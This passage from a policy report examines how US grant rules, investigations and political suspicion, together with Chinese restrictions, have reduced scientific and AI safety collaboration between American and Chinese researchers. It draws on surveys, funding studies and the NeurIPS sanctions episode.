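where p is the chance, as she sees it, that the paper leads to such an inquiry, L is the loss and g is the gain. The break-even chance is 0.5 ÷ 80, or 1 in 160. If the rules are clear and she knows she has followed them, she might put the chance at 1 in 1,000. Her expected loss is then 0.08 points, well below the gain, and she writes the paper. If the rules are vague, she cannot tell whether an unpaid lecture or a visiting student's scholarship counts as a foreign tie that she must report. She might then put the chance at 1 in 100. Her expected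 loss rises to 0.8 points and she declines, although the paper is the same and she has done nothing wrong in either case.

The risk of losing a job was probably lower than many scientists feared. Even if the 122 people who left their jobs after NIH inquiries had all been among the life scientists with Chinese co-authors, only about 1 in 290 of that group would have lost a job over eight years. That figure covers all of a person's Chinese ties and includes people who had hidden contracts, so the risk from one more properly reported paper must have been much smaller. The risk may have been higher for scientists of Chinese descent, but nobody outside NIH can check. *China Initiative Still Haunted* (Cheng, 2024), a data-journalism project on biomedical research, reports that no data on citizenship or national origin were available for the 651 allegations NIH had received.

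Scientists had no such figures when the inquiries began, but they could see what happened to colleagues. Physics Today's *Trade wars and other geopolitical tensions strain US–China scientific collaborations* describes a researcher whose university barred him from campus, as MIT barred Chen, and gave his grants to other people. His group shrank from 15 members to 3.

Several specialists blamed vague rules. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities told Physics Today that the agencies should state their rules clearly and make them consistent with one another. At an event held by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2021), the legal scholar Margaret Lewis argued that reporting rules should distinguish administrative mistakes from active hiding of funds, and that criminal law should apply only to hiding. Wagner and Simon (2026), who favour a more open policy, still complained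 that officials condemned collaboration with China without explaining which kinds were risky. NIH has listed 26 items that researchers must disclose, according to Cheng. The list makes the rules clearer, but a longer form also gives researchers more chances to make mistakes.

The Chronicle of Higher Education's *How University Research Landed on the Front Lines* reports that some universities also discouraged certain work in China and turned down money from some Chinese companies, because they expected lawmakers to clamp down if the universities did not act first.

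Some of this deterrence is intended, because a professor with a secret contract ought to worry about an inquiry. But vague rules also deter people who have nothing to hide, and those people have no reason to consider what their work is worth to anyone else. The professor in the example weighs half a point of benefit to her own career and does not count any benefit the paper would have had for other scientists or patients.

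### What scientists of Chinese descent reported

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey of 1,304 scientists, all in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* and SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, summarise their main answers as follows.

| Response | Share |
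|---|---|
| Felt unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Avoided applying for federal grants | 45% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Found it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |

Only 51 percent of respondents felt unsafe; the 72 percent figure also includes the 21 percent who were unsure. The answers about grants closely match the interviews. Of the respondents who avoided federal grants, 84 percent said they feared liability for mistakes in the forms. Engineers and computer scientists were more likely than others to avoid federal money. Kai Li, a Princeton computer scientist who was not involved in the survey, told Physics World the same thing. There is little other evidence directly about the fields AI researchers come from.

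The sample probably exaggerates the fear. The preprint *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports that respondents were recruited through 11 professional associations and the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that campaigned against the China Initiative. Nobody knows how many people received the invitation, so there is no response rate. Frightened or angry scientists are more likely to belong to such a group and more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both biases make the effect look larger than it was. The percentages are poor estimates for all scientists of Chinese descent, but the survey does show that at least several hundred established professors felt this way.

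The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many scientists of other origins felt the same. For *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, Lee and Li (2021) surveyed about 2,000 researchers, some Chinese and some not. About 42 percent of the Chinese scientists felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with 8.6 percent of the others, according to the South China Morning Post's *US scientists keep ties with Chinese peers despite crackdown*. More than 90 percent of each group thought that limiting collaboration with China would harm academia.

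Xie and colleagues also measured actual departures, using the addresses on more than 200 million papers to trace scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States. Departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and two thirds of those who left went to China. But departures had already been rising steadily, so part of the increase would probably have happened anyway. SCCEI notes that most China-born scientists in the United States intend to stay. Jia and colleagues found signs that life scientists with Chinese co-authors had become more likely to emigrate, but too few had left to affect the study's results.

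### Lost grants and new subjects

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied what scientists did rather than how they said they felt. They selected researchers in the United States, across science and engineering, who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013, had kept publishing and had led or co-led at least one grant. They matched these researchers with scientists whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries, using field, career stage, earlier funding, output, citations and several other traits. This left 6,926 scientists with co-authors in China and 13,685 without. Before 2019 the two groups were nearly identical on every trait measured, which makes the comparison fairer than the one between American life scientists.

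After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the comparison group would lead one to expect. The figure comes from a difference-in-differences regression on the logarithm of each scientist's annual funding, which gave a coefficient of −0.193. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so

ln(actual ÷ expected) = −0.193

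actual ÷ expected = e^(−0.193) ≈ 0.825

1 − 0.825 = 0.175, or 17.5 percent

Converting the coefficient of −0.193 to a 17.5 percent fall works well if everyone has some funding every year. But the data contain 206,110 observations, ten years for each of the 20,611 scientists, so they must include years without a grant. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one dollar to every amount first. A scientist who goes from $100,000 to nothing then counts as a fall of 11.5 in the logarithm. If just 17 in every 1,000 scientists suffered that loss and nobody else lost any funding, the coefficient would already be close to −0.193, even though the group's total funding might have fallen by only a few percent. The number of federal grants, which Li and colleagues also measured, fell by only about 2 or 3 percent. The scientists with Chinese co-authors very probably did lose federal money, but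 17.5 percent may well overstate how much.

The scientists may have stopped applying for grants, as many in the survey said they had, or reviewers may have become less willing to fund people with Chinese connections. Li and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had records of grants awarded but not of applications.

Scientists with Chinese co-authors also became more likely than others to stop publishing. Li and colleagues counted a scientist as having left research after three years in a row without a paper. The two groups left at the same rate until 2019, but by the end of 2021, 92 percent of those with Chinese co-authors were still active, compared with 95 percent of the others. Asian scientists made up 56 percent of the group with Chinese co-authors but 64 percent of its departures. The losses were heaviest in engineering and computing and in the mathematical and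 physical sciences. Some of these scientists may have continued their research at companies that do not publish, as is common in computing.

Other scientists stayed but changed their research topics. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those the scientist had cited in the previous five-year period. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals and 1 means no overlap. The average score rose from 0.507 to 0.527 among scientists with Chinese co-authors and from 0.505 to 0.518 in the comparison group. The difference is statistically significant but small, and most scientists evidently stayed close to their old work. The shift already appeared in papers published before a scientist's next grant, so new funding can't be the whole explanation. Several scientists interviewed by Jia and colleagues had also changed direction, and two of them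 feared that their future work would matter less because they had done their best research with colleagues in China.

The scientists who moved further from their old topics seem to have protected their funding. They received about as much federal money as comparison scientists who had also moved, while those who kept their topics fell behind. This does not prove that moving helped, because scientists who can switch fields may be more resourceful or better connected.

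Changing topics did not help everyone. In high-risk fields such as nanotechnology, particle physics and digital hardware, scientists who moved further from their original topics lost more funding. However, these fields are called high-risk because many people left them, so the scientists who remained probably did not fare well either. Younger researchers were somewhat more likely than older ones to change topics but gained no measurable protection. Senior researchers lost more money overall, but changing topics reduced their losses.

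Li and colleagues found no clear sign that changing topics protected Asian scientists' funding either. This may be because suspicion attaches to a person's origin, which a new topic doesn't change, or because the effect was too small to detect in only part of the sample. Asian scientists with no Chinese co-authors changed topics about as much as those who had them, which suggests that they also felt exposed.

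### Scientists who kept their ties

Many scientists kept working with China, and in 2022 Jenny Lee, the University of Arizona researcher behind the survey with a comparison group, described how. Some sought grants from non-federal funders, which check collaborators' backgrounds less strictly, as Chik reported in the South China Morning Post. One researcher continued his collaborations but avoided any transfer of money between the two countries. Others brought in partners from third countries, or used only open data or data that came entirely from the foreign side. In terms of the worked example, these scientists lowered p and could still write the paper.

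Lee did not say how many people used these workarounds, and they did not always work. One of her examples is a scientist who travelled to China at personal expense, then spent months on legal appeals to show that nothing improper had happened. During that time, the scientist lost their laboratory, funding and staff.

On average, other American funders do not seem to have replaced the lost federal money either. In Li and colleagues' data, funding from all American sources fell by 17.1 percent on the same imperfect scale, almost as much as federal funding. Funding from all countries fell by 10.8 percent, but that estimate is less certain. The database covers grants from companies and universities poorly, so it may have missed some of the money that scientists found elsewhere.

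Early in the pandemic, Lee and Haupt found in *Scientists in the US and China Collaborating on COVID-19* that researchers in the two countries were working together more than ever despite the political tensions. In a later presentation, *US-China collaboration in science for the global common good*, they noted that more recent research showed a decline. The urgency of a shared problem may have made joint work worth the risk for a while.

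Some collaboration continued in secret. A doctoral student told Cheng that he had worked remotely with a Harvard team while he was an undergraduate in Beijing. When he submitted the papers, the team asked him to leave out their names and their institution. This is one person's account, but if others did the same, counts of joint papers overstate the decline in cooperation. It would also mean that a campaign to make scientists disclose their foreign ties had led some to hide them. An assistant professor of chemistry at the University of Connecticut told Cheng that she no longer accepted students on Chinese government scholarships, although doing so was legal, because she feared an investigation.

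*Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politicisation of health research, reports that NIH director Monica Bertagnolli has since acknowledged that government actions unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues. She promised to work with universities to repair the relationship. But Junming Huang, one of the researchers behind the survey of 1,304 scientists, told Physics World that attitudes took a year to change after the China Initiative began, and that he expected the recovery to take longer. By then some scientists will have spent years working on new subjects with new partners, and may have little reason to return to their earlier collaborations.

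## What now limits contact between AI researchers in the two countries?

An American AI safety researcher who takes no federal money can still lawfully write a paper with a colleague at most Chinese universities. The newest American limits are conditions on grants. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has refused to fund university research with an organisation on any of 13 government lists, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced that it will follow. A bill in Congress would extend a similar ban to every federal agency, and the White House has proposed a rule that would cover China as a whole. China restricts its own researchers through espionage and data laws, travel limits and, since March 2026, a boycott of one of the field's main conferences.

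### The Pentagon's lists

Restricted-party lists name foreign organisations and people with whom the US government bars some or all dealings. UCSF, a University of California campus, reminds its researchers that these lists rest on different laws and forbid different things. For example, the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to those named on it, while the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies keeps those companies out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Neither list forbids professors in the United States and China to write papers together.

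The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, uses these lists to restrict how its research money is spent. Its 2026 guidance includes 13 lists, up from four the year before, according to the Hogan Lovells briefing *Department of War Updates Its Research Security Decision Matrix*. The guidance, written for officials who review grant proposals, bars universities from spending the department's money on research with a listed organisation or its employees, or on research that uses the organisation's equipment (Department of War, 2026). The ban applies to joint work described in the proposal. An assistant secretary can waive the ban on work with listed universities, case by case, if a waiver serves national security.

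The guidance is more lenient about past papers. If an applicant has published in the last five years with someone at a listed institution, officials must require mitigation (steps to reduce the risk), which they choose case by case. They should not reject a proposal solely because of co-authorship. But they check co-authors against the lists in force on the day of the review, so a 2023 paper can count against its American author in 2026 if the co-author's university was listed after the paper was written. The guidance also refers to journal papers, while most AI research appears at conferences. Read literally, it might not cover conference papers, though few university lawyers would want to rely on that reading.

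The lists can change quickly. On 14 July 2026 DXY (2026), a Chinese site for doctors, reported that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities were not listed under their own names. Nine days later, the Department of War released a new version of its list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities". That version, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, along with the University of Science and Technology of China, Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, all of which do a good deal of AI research.

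The same document lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences "and select affiliates" and names ten institutes, including the Institute of Computing Technology. It does not name the academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing, which also works on AI. It is unclear whether a project with that institute counts as a project with the academy.

Tsinghua and Peking universities are still not listed as whole institutions, but Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is. It has taken part in expert dialogues with Americans on AI and security. Pentagon research grants do not usually fund such dialogues, so the ban has little direct effect on them. A co-author at an unlisted university also triggers mitigation if they take part in a talent programme considered a threat to national security. The document names the Changjiang Scholar professorship, a common honour among senior Chinese academics,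 as one such programme.

In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American academic institutions to review their academic, financial and research ties with listed bodies.

### The National Science Foundation's ban

The NSF matters more to AI than the NIH does because it funds much of American academic computer science. It used to weigh each project's risks and ask for safeguards. In a letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, it concluded that safeguards were insufficient where a listed organisation was involved. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described the change as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

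Under the new policy, nobody may spend NSF money on research with a listed organisation or its employees. The lead researchers on a grant may not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept research support from one during the grant. When they submit a proposal, they and their university must certify that they comply, and the university must find and stop any forbidden activity before it spends the money. NSF plans to introduce the ban during the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, together with new general guidance on its grants. The University of South Alabama warns applicants on its *Research Security* page that NSF has already begun to incorporate the restrictions.

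*Science* magazine reported that the policy would ban work with "nearly all Chinese research institutions", according to the excerpt in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. That somewhat overstates the effect on AI research, because Tsinghua, which contributed more papers than any other institution to the field's best-known conference in 2025, is not on the lists. Huaqiao Net (2026), a Chinese-language news site, cited the same *Science* report and noted that Tsinghua had recently hired Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, from Berkeley. NSF grantees could still work with him.

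The main uncertainty is what counts as collaboration, which NSF's letter does not define. The law firm Steptoe advises universities in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) that joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data might all count. Research advocates quoted in the *Science* report asked whether a conversation at a conference would count, or co-authoring a paper whose authors had each done their part independently. Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association of research universities, answered that co-authorship is not necessarily collaboration, but that NIH treats it as one sign of collaboration.

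The penalty for guessing wrong may be severe. Steptoe warns that a false certification could bring a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover damages and penalties from those who obtain federal money through false claims. A reckless false statement is enough for liability, and a whistleblower can start the case. The firm advises universities to stop letting professors prepare their own NSF applications and to put a central team in charge of "input from and surveillance by staff" who know the rules. A professor who wants to add a Chinese co-author would then have to persuade an office whose job is to avoid liability.

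In *NSF's Ban on China-Related Entities Seriously Damages US–China Science Cooperation*, a commentary in China's official *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu Dingkun (2026) objects that NSF has stretched the lists far beyond their purpose. Hu points out that American export rules exempt published basic research and that the list of military companies governs only the Pentagon's suppliers. Hu is right about what the lists originally forbade, but a funder may attach conditions to its own money that the law does not impose on everyone, so NSF's policy is a deliberate choice rather than a misreading of the law. John Moolenaar (2026), the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, called the policy "commendable and commonsense" because it stops federal money from supporting work with organisations that the government already considers security risks or human rights abusers.

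### Bills and proposed rules

Moolenaar had tried to go much further in 2025, when the House of Representatives attached his SAFE Research Act to its version of the annual defence bill. Zhang (2025) explained in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* that the act would have denied researchers federal money during any affiliation with a "hostile foreign entity" and for five years afterwards. Researchers who cut their ties within 90 days of the law's passage would have been exempt. Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Agency heads could have granted waivers.

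A professor who breaks the NSF rule risks losing the grant in question or being sued, whereas under the SAFE Research Act a researcher could have lost all federal funding for years over one tie. The act's definition of collaboration included study abroad programmes and conference participation, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). Two associations of research universities complained of "enormously broad definitions" and argued that the existing disclosure rules were working. More than 750 scholars signed a letter against the act, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025).

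Neither the Senate's version of the defence bill nor the final version of December 2025 included the act, so opponents had stopped the government-wide penalty. But the final law contained a narrower clause limiting defence funding for research with certain foreign universities. The Pentagon's guidance cites this clause, and NSF then used the Pentagon's ban as its model.

In May 2026 Moolenaar introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. It would forbid the use of federal research money for collaboration with any organisation on 14 lists, or with people associated with one, and the president or certain cabinet secretaries could add more lists. The bill would settle the question NSF left open by defining collaboration as any activity carried out as part of a federally funded award, such as co-authorship, shared data and software, visiting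 posts and joint supervision of students. A paper written entirely outside the award would not count.

An agency head could waive the ban if national security required it, or if the joint work was essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or security purpose that nobody could reasonably achieve without it. A joint test for a dangerous capability that has appeared in models from both countries might qualify. The agency would have to explain each waiver to Congress in writing within 30 days, including who received it and why. Few officials are likely to want to do that for a professor's paper. *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026), the American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the bill, shows six co-sponsors, all Republicans, and no action in the House since the bill was introduced. A companion bill is before the Senate.

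The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the White House, published a broader proposal on 29 May 2026. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, reports that it would stop grantees from using federal award money for any collaboration with foreign adversaries, "countries of particular concern" or countries under certain security restrictions, even if the particular university is not on a list. A political appointee could allow exceptions. The rule would also apply to multinational projects, so one Chinese member could force American grantees to leave a consortium. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, expected most universities to limit their foreign work and ask for an exception only when they had to.

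OMB had hoped to have the rule in force by 1 October. By mid-July it had received nearly 300,000 comments, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). Congress then forbade it to finalise the rule, or anything substantially similar, on or before 11 December 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the law does not stop OMB from finalising the rule after that date.

Some US agencies have begun to restrict co-authorship with foreign researchers without waiting for a new law. *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* (Science, May 2026) reported that units of NIH were privately telling grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even if all the work took place in the United States. According to R&D World, one NIH institute wanted universities to promise that American authors would not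 work again with the foreign co-authors it had flagged. NASA, which is barred from funding bilateral work with China, warned some grantees that papers with Chinese co-authors might have broken its rules. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities accepted that agencies should assess the risk of each collaboration, but said the new approach seemed to be "more about who you publish with than what science you are actually publishing" (Brainard, 2026, *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*).

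### Would a joint AI safety paper be allowed?

Suppose a professor at an American university studies whether language models behave differently when they detect a test. She wants to write a paper with a colleague in China as part of a federally funded project. Whether she can depends on who pays her and where the colleague works.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Colleague at Fudan (listed) | Colleague at Tsinghua (not listed) |
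|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon funding rule | In force | Barred if the joint work is in the proposal; an earlier joint paper calls for mitigation | Allowed, sometimes with mitigation |
| NSF policy | Announced, planned for fiscal 2027 | Probably barred | Allowed |
| SAFE Research Act | Dropped in December 2025 | Probably barred, with a possible loss of all federal funding | Unclear, but she would have had to disclose it |
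| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Introduced, not passed | Barred without a waiver | Allowed |
| OMB proposal | Congress has blocked it until after 11 December | Barred without an exception | Barred without an exception |

If a charity paid for the paper instead, none of these rules would clearly forbid it, though the SAFE Research Act might have punished her for the tie itself. Keeping the two projects apart is hard, because a doctoral student may draw a salary from the NSF grant while helping with both, and the experiments may run on processors bought with the grant. Apart from the waivers, the rules apply regardless of the paper's subject, so a study of how to stop a model from helping terrorists is treated the same as a study of how to make it faster.

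None of the five rules applies to researchers at companies and charities that hold no federal award. Much AI safety research is therefore exempt from them, though sanctions, export controls and visa rules still apply.

Visa policy limits who can meet in person, study and take jobs, though co-authors can still write papers from different countries. The 2020 proclamation against students and scholars with Chinese military ties began a confusing period. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", and a few months later President Trump spoke of welcoming 600,000 of them. In July 2026 AIP reported new limits on how long foreign students may stay. Policies have changed several times in less than two years, and a doctorate in machine learning takes five or six, so a student starting one can't know which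 rules will apply by the end.

### China's own limits

China widened its anti-espionage law in July 2023. The law already covered state secrets and intelligence, and now covers other documents, data and materials related to "national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define. A researcher who sends a foreign colleague an unpublished report on a Chinese model's dangerous capabilities can't be sure whether the law covers the report. Vague American disclosure rules created a similar problem after 2018, but a mistake under the Chinese law may lead to prison rather than a lost grant.

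China's rules on exporting data are somewhat clearer. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation may leave the country without a security review if it contains no personal information and no "important data", which roughly means data that could harm national security if it leaked. A set of test questions for a model would usually meet these conditions. Records of real conversations with a chatbot are among the best evidence of how people misuse it, but they contain a lot of personal information and may need further clearance.

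Chinese authorities also limit travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In 2026 the authorities kept the founders of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China during a review of its sale to Meta. That dispute was about the ownership of valuable technology, not safety research. But such limits are most likely to affect employees of leading Chinese AI companies, who are often the people who know most about the risks of their companies' models.

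These Chinese rules make it harder to share unpublished results and discuss them in person, which is a large part of how researchers compare evaluations. None of the rules forbids a joint AI safety paper as such.

### The NeurIPS sanctions error

In March 2026, a wrong link on the website of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, did more visible damage to contact between American and Chinese AI researchers than most laws have. NeurIPS is among the most prestigious AI conferences and publishes a good deal of safety research. A foundation based in San Diego runs it, so US sanctions law applies wherever it meets.

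On Monday 23 March the foundation published a handbook for the 2026 meeting, to be held in Sydney in December. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook ruled out "services", including peer review and publication, for anyone representing a sanctioned organisation. It linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several kinds of sanctions, including a list of Chinese companies in whose shares Americans may not invest. Although that list restricts only investment, the handbook seemed to exclude anyone representing an organisation that appeared in the tool, including researchers at Huawei and the facial recognition company Megvii.

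On Wednesday 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, called on researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviews. On Thursday Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, joined the protest by announcing that she would not referee any papers that year, although neither her employer nor her nationality was affected.

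On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists, accused the organisers of "political sycophancy" in a commentary. It said it would no longer fund trips to the 2026 meeting or recognise papers accepted there, AFP reported in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The same day, the organisers apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. They replaced the link with one to the Treasury's list of people and companies under full sanctions, and said they had only ever meant to apply that list. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) quotes them welcoming submissions "from all compliant institutions and individuals", as in previous years.

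This was almost purely over-compliance. No official had asked for a wider ban, and a sanctions specialist could have established in a few hours that the law did not require one. The organisers of an AI conference could also have looked up two precedents. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE restricted researchers from Huawei, then backed down after Chinese scientists protested. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. But the organisers, like cautious university administrators, had more to lose by being too permissive than by being too strict.

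The organisers corrected their mistake within four days, but The Wire China found in April that CAST still refused to count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at earlier meetings told the magazine that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another scientist was still undecided because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies and had different constraints. CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making their events more competitive.

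By then Chinese researchers were staying away because taking part might look disloyal at home, not because of the American rule. The same fear has kept American scientists out of lawful projects with China. The Sydney programme will give some idea of how many stayed away, because it can be compared with 2025, when China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented at NeurIPS. A fall in China's share would be hard to explain by a decline in Chinese research. Papers from mixed teams deserve the most attention, because a Chinese author can move a purely Chinese paper to another conference more easily than one whose American co-authors want it at NeurIPS.

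### What the publication record shows for AI

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who has analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years, told The Wire China that AI partnerships between the two countries peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has been falling in recent years. Joint technical research overall peaked in the same year. Meanwhile, China's own output has grown sharply. Authors based in China led 40 percent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, brought out in 2025, about double the level of 2020.

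Falling shares are difficult to interpret when one country is growing so fast. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, deal with this by asking how many joint papers one would expect from the two countries' overall activity. They used almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each year they built a statistical model that keeps each country's total collaborations and number of partner countries about the same on average, but otherwise lets chance decide who works with whom. They then calculated

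z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much the number varies by chance. If the model expected 100 joint papers with a standard deviation of 10, and the countries had written 130, z would be 3. Gallo and colleagues treat an average above 2 as a significant tie. The method can show that a small number matters. Tunisia wrote only 52 AI papers with France in 2021 and Italy wrote 198, but the French papers made up 15 percent of Tunisia's collaborations and only 5 percent of Italy's.

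Researchers in the United States and China wrote more AI papers together in 2021 than in 2000, but both their collaboration and the rate at which they cited each other had fallen further and further below the model's predictions. The gap was already widening in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative, so the initiative's investigations cannot have started it.

Politics may not be the main reason for the gap either. Gallo and colleagues found that the countries producing the most AI research were mostly drifting apart from one another. This was true even of the biggest European countries, though France and Germany, for example, have nothing like the China Initiative between them. Perhaps researchers in large countries find more of their partners at home and in smaller neighbouring countries as their national research systems grow. The study is good evidence that AI research is forming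 around two centres, but weak evidence of how suspicion affected this. Its collaboration data also end in 2021, before the newest rules.

Britain and Germany have moved towards the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have moved towards China and away from the United States, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have grown closer to both. Over the last five years of the data, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17. Researchers in the countries close to both could host joint work that Americans and Chinese find hard to organise directly, but American funding rules would still apply to an NSF-funded laboratory in California that wrote a paper with researchers in Paris and at Fudan.

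Gallo and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that cross-border collaboration produces better science. That may well be true of AI, where each country has people and models that the other lacks. But scientists who attract foreign partners tend to be stronger to begin with, as the American life scientists with Chinese co-authors were. Some of the extra impact of joint papers therefore comes from the strength of the scientists who write them, and forbidding such papers would harm science less than one would expect from the raw difference in impact.

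Neither Zhang nor Gallo and colleagues count AI safety papers separately. Nor does *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences into five subfields, such as computer vision and machine learning. Safety research is spread across several of these. It might have been harmed less than the rest of AI, because so much of it receives no federal grants, or more, because the field is so small that it makes a large difference when a few people stop writing to each other.

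The people whom The Wire China interviewed described more caution than the totals suggest. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was the conference's communications chair in 2025, had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and said that people worried about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading public university in the United States, whose research is all public, was careful in dealing with Chinese colleagues because he feared scrutiny. He also found it very hard to attract any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, the two leading universities that the Pentagon has not listed as whole institutions.

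## When is talking to Chinese AI safety experts treated as disloyalty?

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol about the dangers of AI, with two Chinese experts among the four speakers. Six weeks later Senator Tom Cotton cited the event when he asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the American debate about data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on. Critics objected to the guests themselves. The funding rules were irrelevant because the speakers had not needed a federal grant to take part.

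There is good evidence that Chinese propagandists have attacked American data centres. But Cotton and the think tank whose findings he repeated offered little evidence about AI safety researchers beyond the fact that the two Chinese guests held official posts and had appeared in state media.

### The panel at the Capitol

The Chinese guests, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who organised a 2023 open letter on AI risk, and David Krueger, who researches AI safety at the University of Montreal.

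Xue is a science policy scholar at Tsinghua University, where he heads the Institute for AI International Governance. He also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry. Zeng runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on the same committee. The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that Sanders told the audience about both committee posts. He did not mention that Xue is also a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet.

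Zeng said that nobody yet had the scientific evidence or a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from causing a catastrophe. He thought it might be mathematically impossible to prove an AI system completely safe, and he opposed letting AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Xue rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the two countries and asked for "safe zones" in which their scientists could develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. Neither man mentioned data centres or export controls. But Zeng said that both of them had backed a call to stop superintelligence, and critics could fairly ask whom that would benefit, since whichever country is ahead would lose the most by stopping.

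Some of the criticism came before anyone on the panel had spoken. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Pat Harrigan complained that Sanders was giving China a seat at the table just after Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel*.

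Part of this is an ordinary disagreement about policy. In *Bernie the Dupe*, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion newsletter, Butler argued that a government that uses advanced technology to repress minorities is not a reliable partner, and that the Soviet Union often broke its agreements. Someone could believe both claims without doubting Sanders's loyalty, though Butler also called him China's "useful AI idiot". Crawford's charge is harder to defend because it treats the conversation itself as the danger, and Sanders livestreamed the panel, so there was little to leak.

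Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The two governments were considering AI as a topic for their summit in Beijing that May. His argument is a good answer to the claim that contact is disloyal, but a weaker one to the claim that contact should be left to officials, who have instructions and intelligence briefings. Tegmark argued on the panel that cooperation does not need trust. He said that Reagan and Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew that the other had no interest in a nuclear war.

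Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that tries to win conservatives over to AI safety, told Axios that the Chinese Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary. He said the US should talk to China only from a position of strength (*Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, 2026).

### The wider charge of foreign influence

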